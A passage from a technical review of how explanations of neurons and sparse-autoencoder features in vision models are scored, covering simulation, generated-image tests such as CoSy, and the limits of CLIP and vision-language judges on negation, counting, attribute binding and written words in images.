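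The linear explanations lead partly because the comparison favors them. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version uses an average of 4.7 concepts, with weights fitted to the neuron's activations on other images from the same dataset, while the older methods use one phrase. The linear explanations may also benefit from having a SigLIP model as the judge, so Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with a CLIP model. On ResNet-50, the SigLIP version's score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, the largest drop of any method, but it still ranked first, and the order of the other four methods did not change.

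A second score measures whether the prediction errors matter to the network. The evaluator replaces the neuron's activation with the predicted one, after rescaling, and measures how much the loss $L$ changes on each image. The benchmark is the change that results from replacing the activation with its average:

$$1-\frac{\sum_x|L_{\text{predicted}}(x)-L(x)|}{\sum_x|L_{\text{average}}(x)-L(x)|}.$$

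Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average every time scores 0. On ResNet-50, MILAN scored 0.014, Network Dissection 0.017, CLIP-Dissect 0.022 and the better linear explanations 0.073. Replacing a neuron in the network with predictions from any of these methods' descriptions is therefore hardly better than replacing it with a constant.

The fault could lie with the descriptions, the judge or the neurons, which may have no simple description. Oikarinen and Weng think the neurons are a large part of the problem. Some neurons in the transformer models reached correlations above 0.9, so the judge can predict activations well when a neuron responds to something the judge recognises. It could still do poorly on textures or other properties that SigLIP may recognise less reliably.

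### Generating images from the description

A test on real photographs is uninformative if hardly any of them match the description. CoSy, a framework by Kopf and colleagues, avoids this problem by using Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a text-to-image model, to generate 50 images from the description. The evaluator runs these images through the model under study and compares the component's activations with those on a control set of real images, such as the ImageNet validation set.

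The first of CoSy's two scores is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the share of pairs, each with one generated and one control image, in which the generated image has the higher activation. If $B$ is the set of activations on generated images and $A$ the set on control images,

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf 1[a<b],$$

where $\mathbf 1[a<b]$ is 1 if $a<b$ and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5. The second score is the mean difference, which measures how far apart the two averages are in units of the control activations' standard deviation $s_A$:

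$$\text{mean difference}=\frac{\bar b-\bar a}{s_A}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activations are 5, 4 and 2 on three generated images and 3, 1, 0 and 0 on four control images. The generated image has the higher activation in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a generated and a control image, so the AUC is 11/12 = 0.92. The average activations are 3.67 and 1, and the controls' standard deviation is 1.41, so the mean difference is (3.67 − 1)/1.41 = 1.89. If the highest activation were 50 instead of 5, the AUC would still be 0.92 because it depends only on the order of the activations, but that one image would raise the mean difference to 12.5.

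Both scores mainly test whether the described thing activates the component. They say little about what else does. For the neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, "dog faces" would get an AUC close to 1, because the few cupcakes in the control set would win very few pairs. In the terms of Huang and colleagues, CoSy is good at exposing Type I errors and poor at exposing Type II errors. It also gives no credit for breadth. If a neuron responds to all grazing animals but slightly more to cows, "cow" will beat the better description. (Both scores also fail some basic tests of a metric, which a later section describes.)

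Kopf and colleagues first tried CoSy on output neurons, whose correct description is the name of their class. Across four ImageNet models, the class names averaged an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen descriptions averaged 0.44 to 0.49. These results show that the test can distinguish correct descriptions from wrong ones when the correct description names a common object and the wrong one is unrelated. They also show that output neurons do not respond to generated images merely because the images are generated.

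### What the image generator adds

The generator can fail to draw the description. MILAN often produces phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which SDXL can't illustrate reliably. Kopf and colleagues think this contributed significantly to MILAN's low scores. They also argue that the descriptions are at fault, because people should be able to understand them. This criticism is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" is clear and may accurately describe what a neuron in an early layer detects.

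Even when the generator draws the right thing, the style or framing may be unsuitable. The researchers compared generated and real images of the same ImageNet class using CLIP embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 with the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the class name, and 0.64 when they asked for a painting. For scenes, the plainer "photo of" worked best. The best prompt therefore depends on whether the component responds to objects or places, which is often what the evaluator is trying to find out.

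With the close-up prompt, the generated images of a class had an average similarity of 0.89 to one another, well above their similarity to real images. Fifty images from one prompt may therefore cover only a narrow range of the images that fit the description. The random seed mattered little, as the average AUC of the correct name never fell below 0.99 for six classes and ten seeds.

Scoring with generated images is harder for specialised models. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tests a network trained on satellite images, where the generated images differed from the real ones in texture and viewing angle. For all three methods tested, a smaller share of the generated images strongly activated the described neurons than for a network trained on ordinary scenes. With CLIP-Dissect, the share was 43 percent for the satellite network and 57 percent for the other. The descriptions may also have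 been worse, so the generator may not account for the whole drop.

### How the methods ranked

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT. INVERT uses a labelled dataset and picks the label whose images a neuron best separates from the rest. The table gives the average AUC for 50 neurons in the second-to-last layer of each model.

| Model | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
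|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT has the highest AUC, or ties for it, in five of the six models. It has an advantage on this score because it also chooses its labels by AUC, on real images. By mean difference, CLIP-Dissect comes first in five models and INVERT only in ViT-B/16. MILAN is last throughout, often scoring close to chance. The image generator can't fully explain MILAN's low scores, since MILAN was also last in the simulation test, which uses no generated images.

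The two kinds of test rate the descriptions very differently. On the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect has an AUC of 0.95 in CoSy and a correlation of 0.19 in simulation. Pictures of the concept CLIP-Dissect names nearly always activate the neuron more than a random photograph does, but the name predicts very little of the neuron's response across ordinary images. A reader who saw only the AUC would greatly overestimate how much of the neuron's behaviour the description covers.

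### Methods that optimise their own test

*LINE* uses generated images to score descriptions and repeatedly search for better ones. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five whose images strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. A language model receives the names with their scores and proposes a new description. SDXL generates five images of it, and the description's score is the neuron's average activation on them. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, *LINE* selects the highest-scoring description. For one neuron, the best starting name was "pool table", with a score of 0.88. In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

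This search criterion is almost the same as one of CoSy's scores. For a given neuron, the control images' average and standard deviation are the same for every description, so ranking descriptions by average activation also ranks them by mean difference. CoSy generates new images, so a description gains nothing from search images that happened to activate the neuron strongly, but the new images come from the same generator. If SDXL tends to put a certain kind of background behind "weightlifting" and the neuron responds to that background, the description will score well in both the search and the test.

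*LINE* acknowledges this concern and reports two checks. One uses FLUX instead of SDXL to generate images during the search, but keeps SDXL for the test. The other correlates activations on real images with SigLIP's predictions. The table gives averages over six models, with 100 neurons from each. Describe-and-Dissect is Bai and colleagues' method.

| Method | AUC | Mean difference | Correlation on real images |
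|---|---|---|---|
| LINE, full search with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, full search with FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE, best starting name only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

The full search comes first on every measure, which *LINE* presents as evidence that its lead is not an artefact of the generator. But compared with taking the best starting name (third row), the search raises the mean difference by 0.70 and the correlation by only 0.002. In three of the six models, the starting name has the higher correlation. With FLUX, the gain in mean difference shrinks to 0.40, so a good part of it seems to depend on the search and the test sharing a generator. The search finds descriptions whose pictures activate the neuron more strongly, but these descriptions are hardly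 better at predicting its response to real images.

All the correlations in the table are also tiny, well below those Oikarinen and Weng reported for CLIP-Dissect. The two studies used different neurons and vocabularies and may have processed SigLIP's output differently, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses generated images to discard descriptions rather than to improve them. Its method, SIEVE, keeps only neurons with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation at least ten times the median. It clusters each neuron's top images and uses CLIP to choose two descriptions per cluster. An image generator then produces pictures from each description. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of real images do. For one neuron, the rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat"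 and 0.26 for "small round beards".

SIEVE then discards every description whose rate is below the average and reports the average of the rest. This raises the score unless all the rates are equal. With rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, the filter raises the average from 0.6 to 0.85 without improving any description. On ResNet-50, SIEVE reports an average rate of 86.3 percent, against 57.9 percent for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the other methods. Without the filter, SIEVE's rate is 72.9 percent, so the filter accounts for nearly half of the lead. The paper doesn't mention applying the filter to the other methods. The selection of neurons helps too, because neurons with a clear preference are presumably easier to describe.

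The paper also compares descriptions of output neurons with the true class names, which requires no generated images. When both methods use the same list of candidate words, SIEVE scores 0.791 on CLIP cos and 0.455 on mpnet cos, and CLIP-Dissect scores 0.787 and 0.446. The large lead almost disappears on this test, which SIEVE does not use to filter its descriptions.

Once a method has used a score to choose its descriptions, that score is no longer independent evidence that they are good. An evaluator needs a different image generator or, better, real images, and should report how many neurons and descriptions the method dropped. Discarding weak descriptions is still sensible for someone who wants only reliable ones, and a search like that of *LINE* can find words that no fixed vocabulary contains.

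### Predicting activations from captions

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, translated the images into text so that a language model could do the predicting. They studied SAE features that have a separate activation for each image patch. Their score comes from a chain of steps:

1. They divide each image into a grid of 16 squares, and the VLM LLaVA 1.5 describes the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
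2. For a given feature, a language model from the Gemma family receives the captions for five top-activating images, with the feature's activation on each square as a whole number from 0 to 10. It writes one sentence about what the feature responds to.
3. Gemma then receives this sentence and the captions for ten other images, five top-activating and five random, and predicts the activation on each of the 160 squares.
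4. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.

For example, Gemma described one feature of an SAE trained on bird photographs as responding to green vegetation, especially the textures, veins and shapes of leaves and grass. The predictions based on that description had a correlation of 0.76 with the true activations.

As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right squares. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01. The score therefore depends on what the captions say about each square, and Gemma can't earn it just by guessing a plausible spread of numbers. The researchers ran this control for only one combination of SAE, image encoder and dataset. They also shuffled the captions rather than the descriptions, so the control doesn't show whether another feature's description would have predicted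 the activations equally well. Mixing top-activating with random images makes this more of a concern, because a vague description may be enough to tell the two groups apart. (This way of sampling also fails a test that a later section covers.)

The researchers then compared Gemma with people on two features, one for tree branches and one for water. Each participant looked at five images with the activations marked, wrote down what the feature responded to, and predicted its activation on ten more images as low, medium or high. The analysis included 16 of the 21 participants. Gemma did better than the average participant on both features, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88 against 0.51 and 0.63.

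To see whether Gemma and the participants agreed, the researchers computed a score for each image. They left out six of the 20 images, on which the feature was not active. On the other 14, Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from slight to very strong. This correlation measures agreement about which images are easy. Two features are too few to test whether Gemma and the participants agree about which features are interpretable. Both found water easier than branches, which alone could produce some of the correlation.

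The score may also underrate a feature, because each step can lose information. Captions leave out visual details, the fixed grid cuts through objects, and many of Gemma's descriptions used generic words. Chiaburu and colleagues accept that a low score may therefore reflect the captions or the language model rather than the feature, and suggest that newer VLMs could work from the images directly. As with MedGemma, the same model writes and tests the descriptions, which Oikarinen and Weng advise against.

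### Disagreement among SAE metrics

Chiaburu and colleagues also computed the caption-based score for 27 combinations of three SAE types, three image encoders and three datasets. The averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. They compared these with six measures that researchers already use for SAEs:

- how accurately the SAE rebuilds the encoder's activations
- the share of features that are active
- how far the SAE's learned directions lie from real patch vectors
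- the highest cosine similarity between any two directions
- the share of feature pairs that are ever active on the same image
- the Monosemanticity Score

None of the six measures correlated strongly (above 0.6 or below -0.6) with the caption-based score. Only three of the 15 pairs among the six measures were strongly correlated, and all three involved the share of active features, the distance from real vectors or the similarity between directions. SAEs with fewer active features had more similar directions, the opposite of what one would expect from the usual theory behind SAEs. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that none of these measures alone can establish that an SAE is interpretable.

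That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence against particular measures is weaker than it looks. The 27 combinations are not independent, because they reuse the same few encoders and datasets. Also, SAEs are meant to have few active features, but most of these had many. In one type, about half of the features were active on a typical patch, and in another, 20 percent were. Only the third type was sparse, with 0.8 percent active.

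The result for the Monosemanticity Score has another problem. Pach and colleagues divide the weighted similarities by the total weight, but the formula Chiaburu and colleagues give divides them by the number of image pairs. Suppose a feature is fully active on 100 identical photographs in a set of 5,794, the size of the bird dataset, and inactive on the rest. The first formula gives 1, the highest possible score, while the second gives about 0.0003 (9,900/33,564,642).

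The second formula therefore gives a feature a lower score if it is active on few images, however similar those images are. This may be why the original neurons in one encoder's final layer had a higher Monosemanticity Score than the SAE features trained on them (0.060 against 0.050), even though the SAE features had a higher caption-based score (0.35 against 0.28).

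## What CLIP and vision-language judges fail to tell apart

Most of the scores described so far depend on a judge model, and they can be reliably higher for the better of two descriptions only if the judge can tell them apart. That is hard when the descriptions differ as little as "pale tail" and "white tail feathers". Gu and colleagues built a test around differences this small and compared its results with CLIP scores.

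### Choosing between two similar images

The researchers trained SAEs on the patch vectors of two image encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They used two datasets of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. For each combination of encoder and dataset, they excluded features that were active too often, almost never or mainly on backgrounds, then drew 1,000 of the rest at random.

Each feature had five pairs of test images. The encoder's vectors for the two images in a pair had to be more similar than those for 99 percent of random pairs, but the feature's activation on one image had to be less than 15 percent of its activation on the other. GPT-5.6-Terra, a VLM, received an explanation of the feature and had to pick the image with the higher activation. Random guessing is right 50 percent of the time, and a broad description such as "a bird" doesn't help when both images show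 similar birds.

The explanation took several forms. One was a sentence that GPT-5.6-Terra had written after looking at the top-activating images. Another was the top-activating images themselves, with heatmaps. The researchers could add images with low activations, or pictures that showed the effect of changing the feature. To make such a picture, they multiplied the feature's activation $z$ on a patch by a factor $\gamma$ and changed the patch's vector $h$ to match:

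$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z\,w,$$

where $w$ is the feature's learned direction. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature and setting it to 2 doubles it. A decoder then turned the edited vectors back into an image. For one feature, the top-activating images suggested pale tail feathers, but also a certain tail pose or birds in flight. In the edited reconstructions the tail became whiter, which favours the first reading.

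The table gives accuracy in percent for each kind of explanation.

| Dataset and encoder | Text description | Top images | Top images, reconstructions | Top and low images | Top and low images, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
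| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Low-activation images helped most, raising accuracy by 4 to 7 points on birds and cars and by about 2 on ImageNet, and they took almost no effort to collect. Using reconstructions as well raised accuracy by another 1 to 2 points on birds and cars but made little difference on ImageNet.

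The reconstructions may help so little because they are imperfect. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the encoder, the feature's activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time. They also tested features of the vector that summarises the whole image. The decoder can't generate a picture from that vector, so they edited the patch features that influence the vector most. The activation then moved in the intended direction 87.0 percent of the time, but the paired test covers only patch features.

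### What the CLIP score missed

The researchers used each kind of visual evidence to write descriptions of 200 features from NABirds and DINOv3, then scored the descriptions in three ways. The last column shows the judge's accuracy when given the evidence itself instead of a sentence about it.

| Evidence | CLIP score of description | Overlap score of description | Accuracy from description | Accuracy from images |
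|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 0.204 | 0.240 | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top images, reconstructions | 0.202 | 0.234 | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Top and low images | 0.202 | 0.248 | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| Top and low images, reconstructions | 0.202 | 0.232 | 67.1% | 72.9% |

The descriptions became more useful for predicting activations, but their CLIP scores did not rise. The least useful set had the highest CLIP score, by a trivial margin. The overlap score did not track usefulness either, since the two most useful sets had its highest and lowest values. An evaluator with only these two scores would have concluded that the low-activation images did not improve the descriptions.

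CLIP may not have misread the birds. Its score measures how well a description fits the top-activating images, while the paired test measures how well the description separates them from similar images. If "pale tail" and "white tail feathers" both fit the top images perfectly, a flawless judge of fit would score them alike, even if the second is better at ruling out other birds. One could check this by giving CLIP the paired test and having it choose the image closer to the description. If it did much worse than GPT-5.6-Terra, the fault would lie in how it encodes the images or the text.

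The result is also narrow, because the comparison covered only birds. Gu and colleagues accept that CLIP, and the Grounding DINO model used for the overlap score, are accurate for common objects such as the ImageNet categories, but they expect problems with fine details that are rare in the training data. The gain in accuracy is about four points, and accuracy itself depends on which features the researchers sample. In another experiment with 200 features from the same dataset and encoder, accuracy with the top images alone was 70.6 percent instead of 63.4.

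GPT-5.6-Terra both writes the descriptions and uses them, as MedGemma did in the test by Wesp and colleagues. Here, though, the SAE's activations determine the right answer, so an error shared by the writer and judge raises the score only if it helps predict those activations. That could sometimes happen, for example if the model consistently mistook one kind of feather for another. Its description would then work well for a second copy of the model but mislead a human reader.

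### Which word belongs to which object

Other research tests CLIP directly by giving it one image and several texts, only one of which is right. This is the same operation as comparing the CLIP scores of rival descriptions. These studies commonly find that CLIP treats a text somewhat like a bag of words, in that it registers which things the text mentions but often misses how those things relate to each other.

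In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) measured this on 20 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families. They generated pictures of two or three objects in different colours and checked the pictures automatically. In the swap test, the wrong captions exchange the colours, as in "a blue cube and a red sphere" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. In the confusion test, the wrong captions can also repeat an object or a colour. The table gives accuracy in percent for objects on a white background.

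| Judge | Two objects, swap | Two objects, confusion | Three objects, swap | Three objects, confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 57.3 | 35.2 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| SigLIP 2 (Giant) | 74.0 | 54.3 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| InternVL3-14B (generative) | 90.3 | 74.8 | 82.5 | 39.8 |
| People | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 96.0 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 6.3 | 16.7 | 0.1 |

In the last test, people chose among 50 captions and the models among 729, so that comparison favours people. SigLIP 2 is clearly better than the older CLIP model with two objects, but with three it is close to guessing in the swap test. It picked the right colour for a single object 91.7 percent of the time, but it has difficulty matching colours to objects when there are several. It also has trouble with position. When the wrong caption swapped the places of two objects, SigLIP 2 scored only 57.4 percent on a white background, though it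 reached 75.9 percent in realistic scenes.

Suppose a neuron responds to white houses with red roofs. A CLIP judge may score "a red house with a white roof" just as high. Averaging over several top-activating images helps only if the errors are independent. A judge that is right 74 percent of the time on one image would then be right 89 percent of the time by majority vote over five. But if the vector for the wrong description lies closer to pictures of houses in general, the error recurs on every image, and averaging can't remove it.

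Scores that compare images with each other may mix up objects' attributes less often than scores that compare images with text. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) cites evidence that CLIP's image vectors can encode which attribute belongs to which object, although image-text cosine similarity does not reliably reflect this.

One experiment adds a false detail to a true description. For an image of elephants near a log, the short text might be "log" and the longer text "log and zebras". A good judge should score the short text higher. CLIP did so in only 34.0 percent of cases, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The figure was 40.2 percent when the false detail was another object and 27.8 percent when it was a relation, such as "elephants away from the log".

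The figure for relations is probably lower because a false relation often names a second object that really is in the picture, so the longer text matches more of the image. CLIP's preference for that text would then partly reflect the second object rather than insensitivity to the error. Either way, a method that writes long descriptions can gain from every correct noun and lose little from wrong claims about how the things relate. Kargi and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy to 76.4 percent by fine-tuning it on contrasts between correct and incorrect parts of captions, so an evaluator could use a better judge of the same type.

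### Negation and number

A model that treats text as a bag of words handles negation poorly. According to *Bi-MCQ* (2026), the 2025 study *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* found near-chance performance on texts with negation. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that CLIP's accuracy on negated objects is about 100 percent minus its accuracy on the objects themselves. If CLIP recognises cats 90 percent of the time, it is right about "no cat" only about 10 percent of the time, on the same images where it failed to recognise the cat. One likely cause is that CLIP saw few examples of negation, which occurs in at most 0.7 percent of training captions according to *Not Just What's There* (2026).

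The grass neuron responds to grass only near animals, so "grass, but not without animals" is a correct, if clumsy, description, while "grass without animals" is the opposite of the truth. A judge that ignores negation will give the two descriptions similar scores. CLIP is therefore poorly suited to scoring descriptions of what a component does not respond to, even though Gu and colleagues' results suggest that low-activation images are among the most useful evidence.

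Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) found in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that CLIP's text encoder does represent negation. A simple linear classifier on one of the encoder's intermediate layers could tell negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99 percent accuracy. On 900 queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, shifting the encoder's activations in the direction the classifier had learned raised the share of top-ranked images that met both conditions from about 46 to 54 percent. So negation is present in the text encoder but has too little influence on its final vector.

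CLIP also has trouble with numbers. In 2023, Paiss and colleagues used special training to teach it to count. According to *SITUATE* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on their test from 33 to 50 percent, and reaching 76 percent required carefully filtered and balanced data. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* traces the problem to captions, in which people count a few objects but write "a group of" or "several" for larger numbers. A component that responds to pairs of animals might therefore get about the same CLIP score for "two sheep", "three sheep" and "sheep", which would leave the evaluator no basis for preferring the description with the correct number.

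### Fine categories and written words

A limited vocabulary can add to the labelling errors caused by CLIP's trouble with fine categories. Bu and Gandelsman labelled components of CLIP with words from a list of 30,000. One component, a combination of a neuron and an attention head, responded most to clothing with butterflies on it, but its strongest label was just "butterfly". For a neuron whose top images showed routers, the strongest label was "kobe". CLIP's visual limitations alone don't explain the second error, because the method reduced each neuron to a single direction, and neurons in this model often need several. Combining the same neuron with one attention head changed the strongest label to "routers".

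Replacing CLIP with another encoder may not change scores much. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) scored people's descriptions of visual features by their similarity to the images, with values from 0.13 to 0.35 and a chance level of 0.19. Results from six alternative encoders correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.94. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the quirks of one encoder, but it is little evidence against errors that all of them share, such as confusing which colour belongs to which object.

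Written words in an image cause a different kind of error. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named, a behavior they called "reading first, looking later". *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat that CLIP labels a goose because the word "Goose" is printed over the picture.

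Misleading words in an image make both CLIP and SigLIP models less accurate, but SigLIP models are less affected. *SCAM* (2025) tested models on photographs of objects next to misleading handwritten words. Adding the words reduced the accuracy of a large CLIP model trained on the LAION-2B dataset from 99.1 to 62.5 percent, and that of a SigLIP model of similar size from 99.7 to 87.3 percent. Across 99 models, the average drop was 26 percentage points.

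If a component's top-activating images include shop signs, packaging or watermarks, the CLIP score will partly reflect whether the description matches the writing in the images. For example, if a component responds to bottles, the brand name on the labels could score higher as a description than "bottle".

Components that respond to text in images can score too low. Liu and colleagues trained sparse dictionaries on individual attention heads in CLIP and found features whose top-activating images looked unrelated but contained similar words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". These features scored low on SemanticLens's clarity measure, although a person reading the words would see at once what the images share.

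Liu and colleagues picked out heads whose features had low clarity or depended strongly on image patches with text, then shifted those heads' attention away from those patches. Accuracy rose by up to 46.9 points on images with misleading words and fell by at most about 1 point on ordinary images. An evaluator who must use CLIP as the judge on a probe set full of signs could apply the same correction to it.

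### Whether generative judges do better

Generative VLMs do much better on some tasks where CLIP is weak. In the tests by Sbrolli and colleagues, InternVL3 could still match three colours to three objects most of the time, which no CLIP or SigLIP model could. But its lead over SigLIP 2 was much smaller on position, where it scored 87.9 percent against SigLIP 2's 75.9 percent in realistic scenes with two objects. Its accuracy also dropped sharply when wrong captions could repeat an object or colour.

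For counting, the choice of model matters more than the type. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact number of dots in every image, while Grok 4.5 did so for 54 percent of images and Qwen3-VL-32B for 48 percent. Written words in an image can still mislead a generative model, since many large VLMs use CLIP's image encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that correcting the encoder substantially improved how several of these VLMs answered questions about images with misleading text.

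Sammani and colleagues used Qwen3-VL to check negation by splitting each query into two yes/no questions, one about whether the image shows the right scene and one about whether the excluded object is present. This way, the judge never has to interpret "no" within a longer description. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL gave nearly the same result for ordinary CLIP, between 44.9 and 46.9 percent, but they belong to one model family and so may make the same mistakes.

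Models also agree well with people on narrow questions of this kind. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which evaluates image generators, people and models answered 5,924 yes/no questions about images. The three leading commercial judges matched the majority human answer about 85 percent of the time, and Qwen3-VL-32B matched it 80 percent. Sbrolli and colleagues' automatic procedure, which used Gemma 3 to check objects' colours and positions, agreed with people in at least 94 percent of cases.

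Questions of degree are harder. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked which of two images expressed a value more strongly, with "about the same" as a third option. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. People agreed with one another 54 percent of the time. With a chance level of about 34 percent, this gives a kappa of 0.20/0.66 = 0.30. The VLMs agreed with each other much more (0.55), but the kappa between their majority and the human majority was only 0.15.

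Most of the disagreement between people and VLMs was over ties. The human majority chose "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, and the VLM majority for only 5. On the other 30 pairs, where people had a preference, the VLMs shared it 22 times. When the task was to say whether a value was present rather than how strongly, the kappa between the automatic system and people was 0.65. A VLM asked which of two descriptions better fits a row of images will probably also tend to pick one even when people would see no difference, and several VLMs may pick the same one.

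Agreement varies just as widely on other tasks. *YANAMI* (2026) reports correlations above 0.80 between a VLM's ratings and experts' ratings. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), rank correlations between a VLM and people ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, close to the correlations between people, but the VLM was too lenient about visual defects. In *SketchVLM* (2026), a VLM rated drawings that models had added to images. Its kappa with people was 0.51, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 between people. In *Lost in Visual Translation* (2026), four VLMs compared originals with badly degraded reconstructions and gave the same answer to only 44.7 percent of the questions. Agreement on one task is therefore a poor guide to how well a VLM will judge a neuron's top-activating images.

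A judge can also agree well with people on average and still miss serious errors. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade descriptions of scientific figures. GPT-4o's ranking of four models correlated at 0.80 with the human ranking, but it caught only 7 percent of the invented content that people found. A judge like that might rank description methods correctly and still approve a description of something that isn't in the images.

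### Prompts and persuasive detail

A judge's verdict can depend on parts of the prompt that should not affect it. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 VLMs whether phrases such as "kicked the bucket" were literal or figurative in a sentence. Some prompts included a picture and told the models to ignore it. A picture that matched the sentence changed 20.5 percent of the answers, and one that showed the wrong meaning changed 19.4 percent. Deleting the instruction to ignore the picture changed 11.6 percent.

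Overall agreement with people was nearly the same without a picture (54.4 percent), with a matching one (53.7 percent) and with a misleading one (54.7 percent), because the changes cancelled out. The task concerns language, so the size of the effect may differ for judging images, but the pattern matters for anyone who scores individual components. Two prompts could give the same average score for a thousand SAE features and disagree about which of them are interpretable. The dot-counting results also show opposing changes, as asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 52 to 22 percent but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 36 to 58 percent.

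In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that VLM judges comparing two answers about an image preferred the more informative one, even when the image contradicted it. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.0 points lower when the more informative answer was wrong than when it was right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 40.6 points lower. Length explains only part of this, because gaps of 44.6 and 33.7 points remained after the researchers made the answers equally long. A judge asked only whether a single description fits might instead favour generic descriptions, because one like "an outdoor scene" can be true of almost any row of images.

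When acting as judges, the models often chose the wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly when asked directly. They also relied very little on the image. GPT-4o agreed with people's preferences 66.5 percent of the time with the image and 65.5 percent without it. These are older models, and newer ones may make more use of the image, but this is easy to test by removing the images and checking whether the judge's accuracy falls.

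Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge first correct both answers against the image and then compare each with the corrected version, which raised accuracy by up to 9.8 percent. When the judge compares descriptions of components, the bias can favour added detail even when it is false, as CLIP's scoring of half-truths does. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs, and one method describes it as "dogs" and another as "brown dogs running on wet sand". If the top-activating images show dogs of many colours in many places, the second description is wrong, but both CLIP and a VLM that compares the two may score it higher, so their agreement would not be evidence that the extra detail is true.

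## Testing a score before trusting it

Before relying on a score, an evaluator should check that it distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. The check has three steps: applying the score to cases with known answers, comparing it with human judgments, and measuring how much it changes when the evaluator varies a detail of the set-up that should not affect it.

### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

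*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) fits 19 evaluation methods into one framework, NeuronEval. Every method starts from two lists. One holds the component's activation on each image, and the other holds labels recording whether each image fits the description. The labels can come from an existing dataset, human raters, a model such as SigLIP, or the prompts used to generate the images. A formula turns the two lists into a score. Because the formula is separate from the source of the labels, a researcher can test it alone, using labels that are certain to be right.

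The table adapts an example from the paper, a neuron that responds to pets. The activations are invented, and a 1 means the image fits the description.

| Image | Activation | "Pet" | "Dog" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bear | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flamingo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
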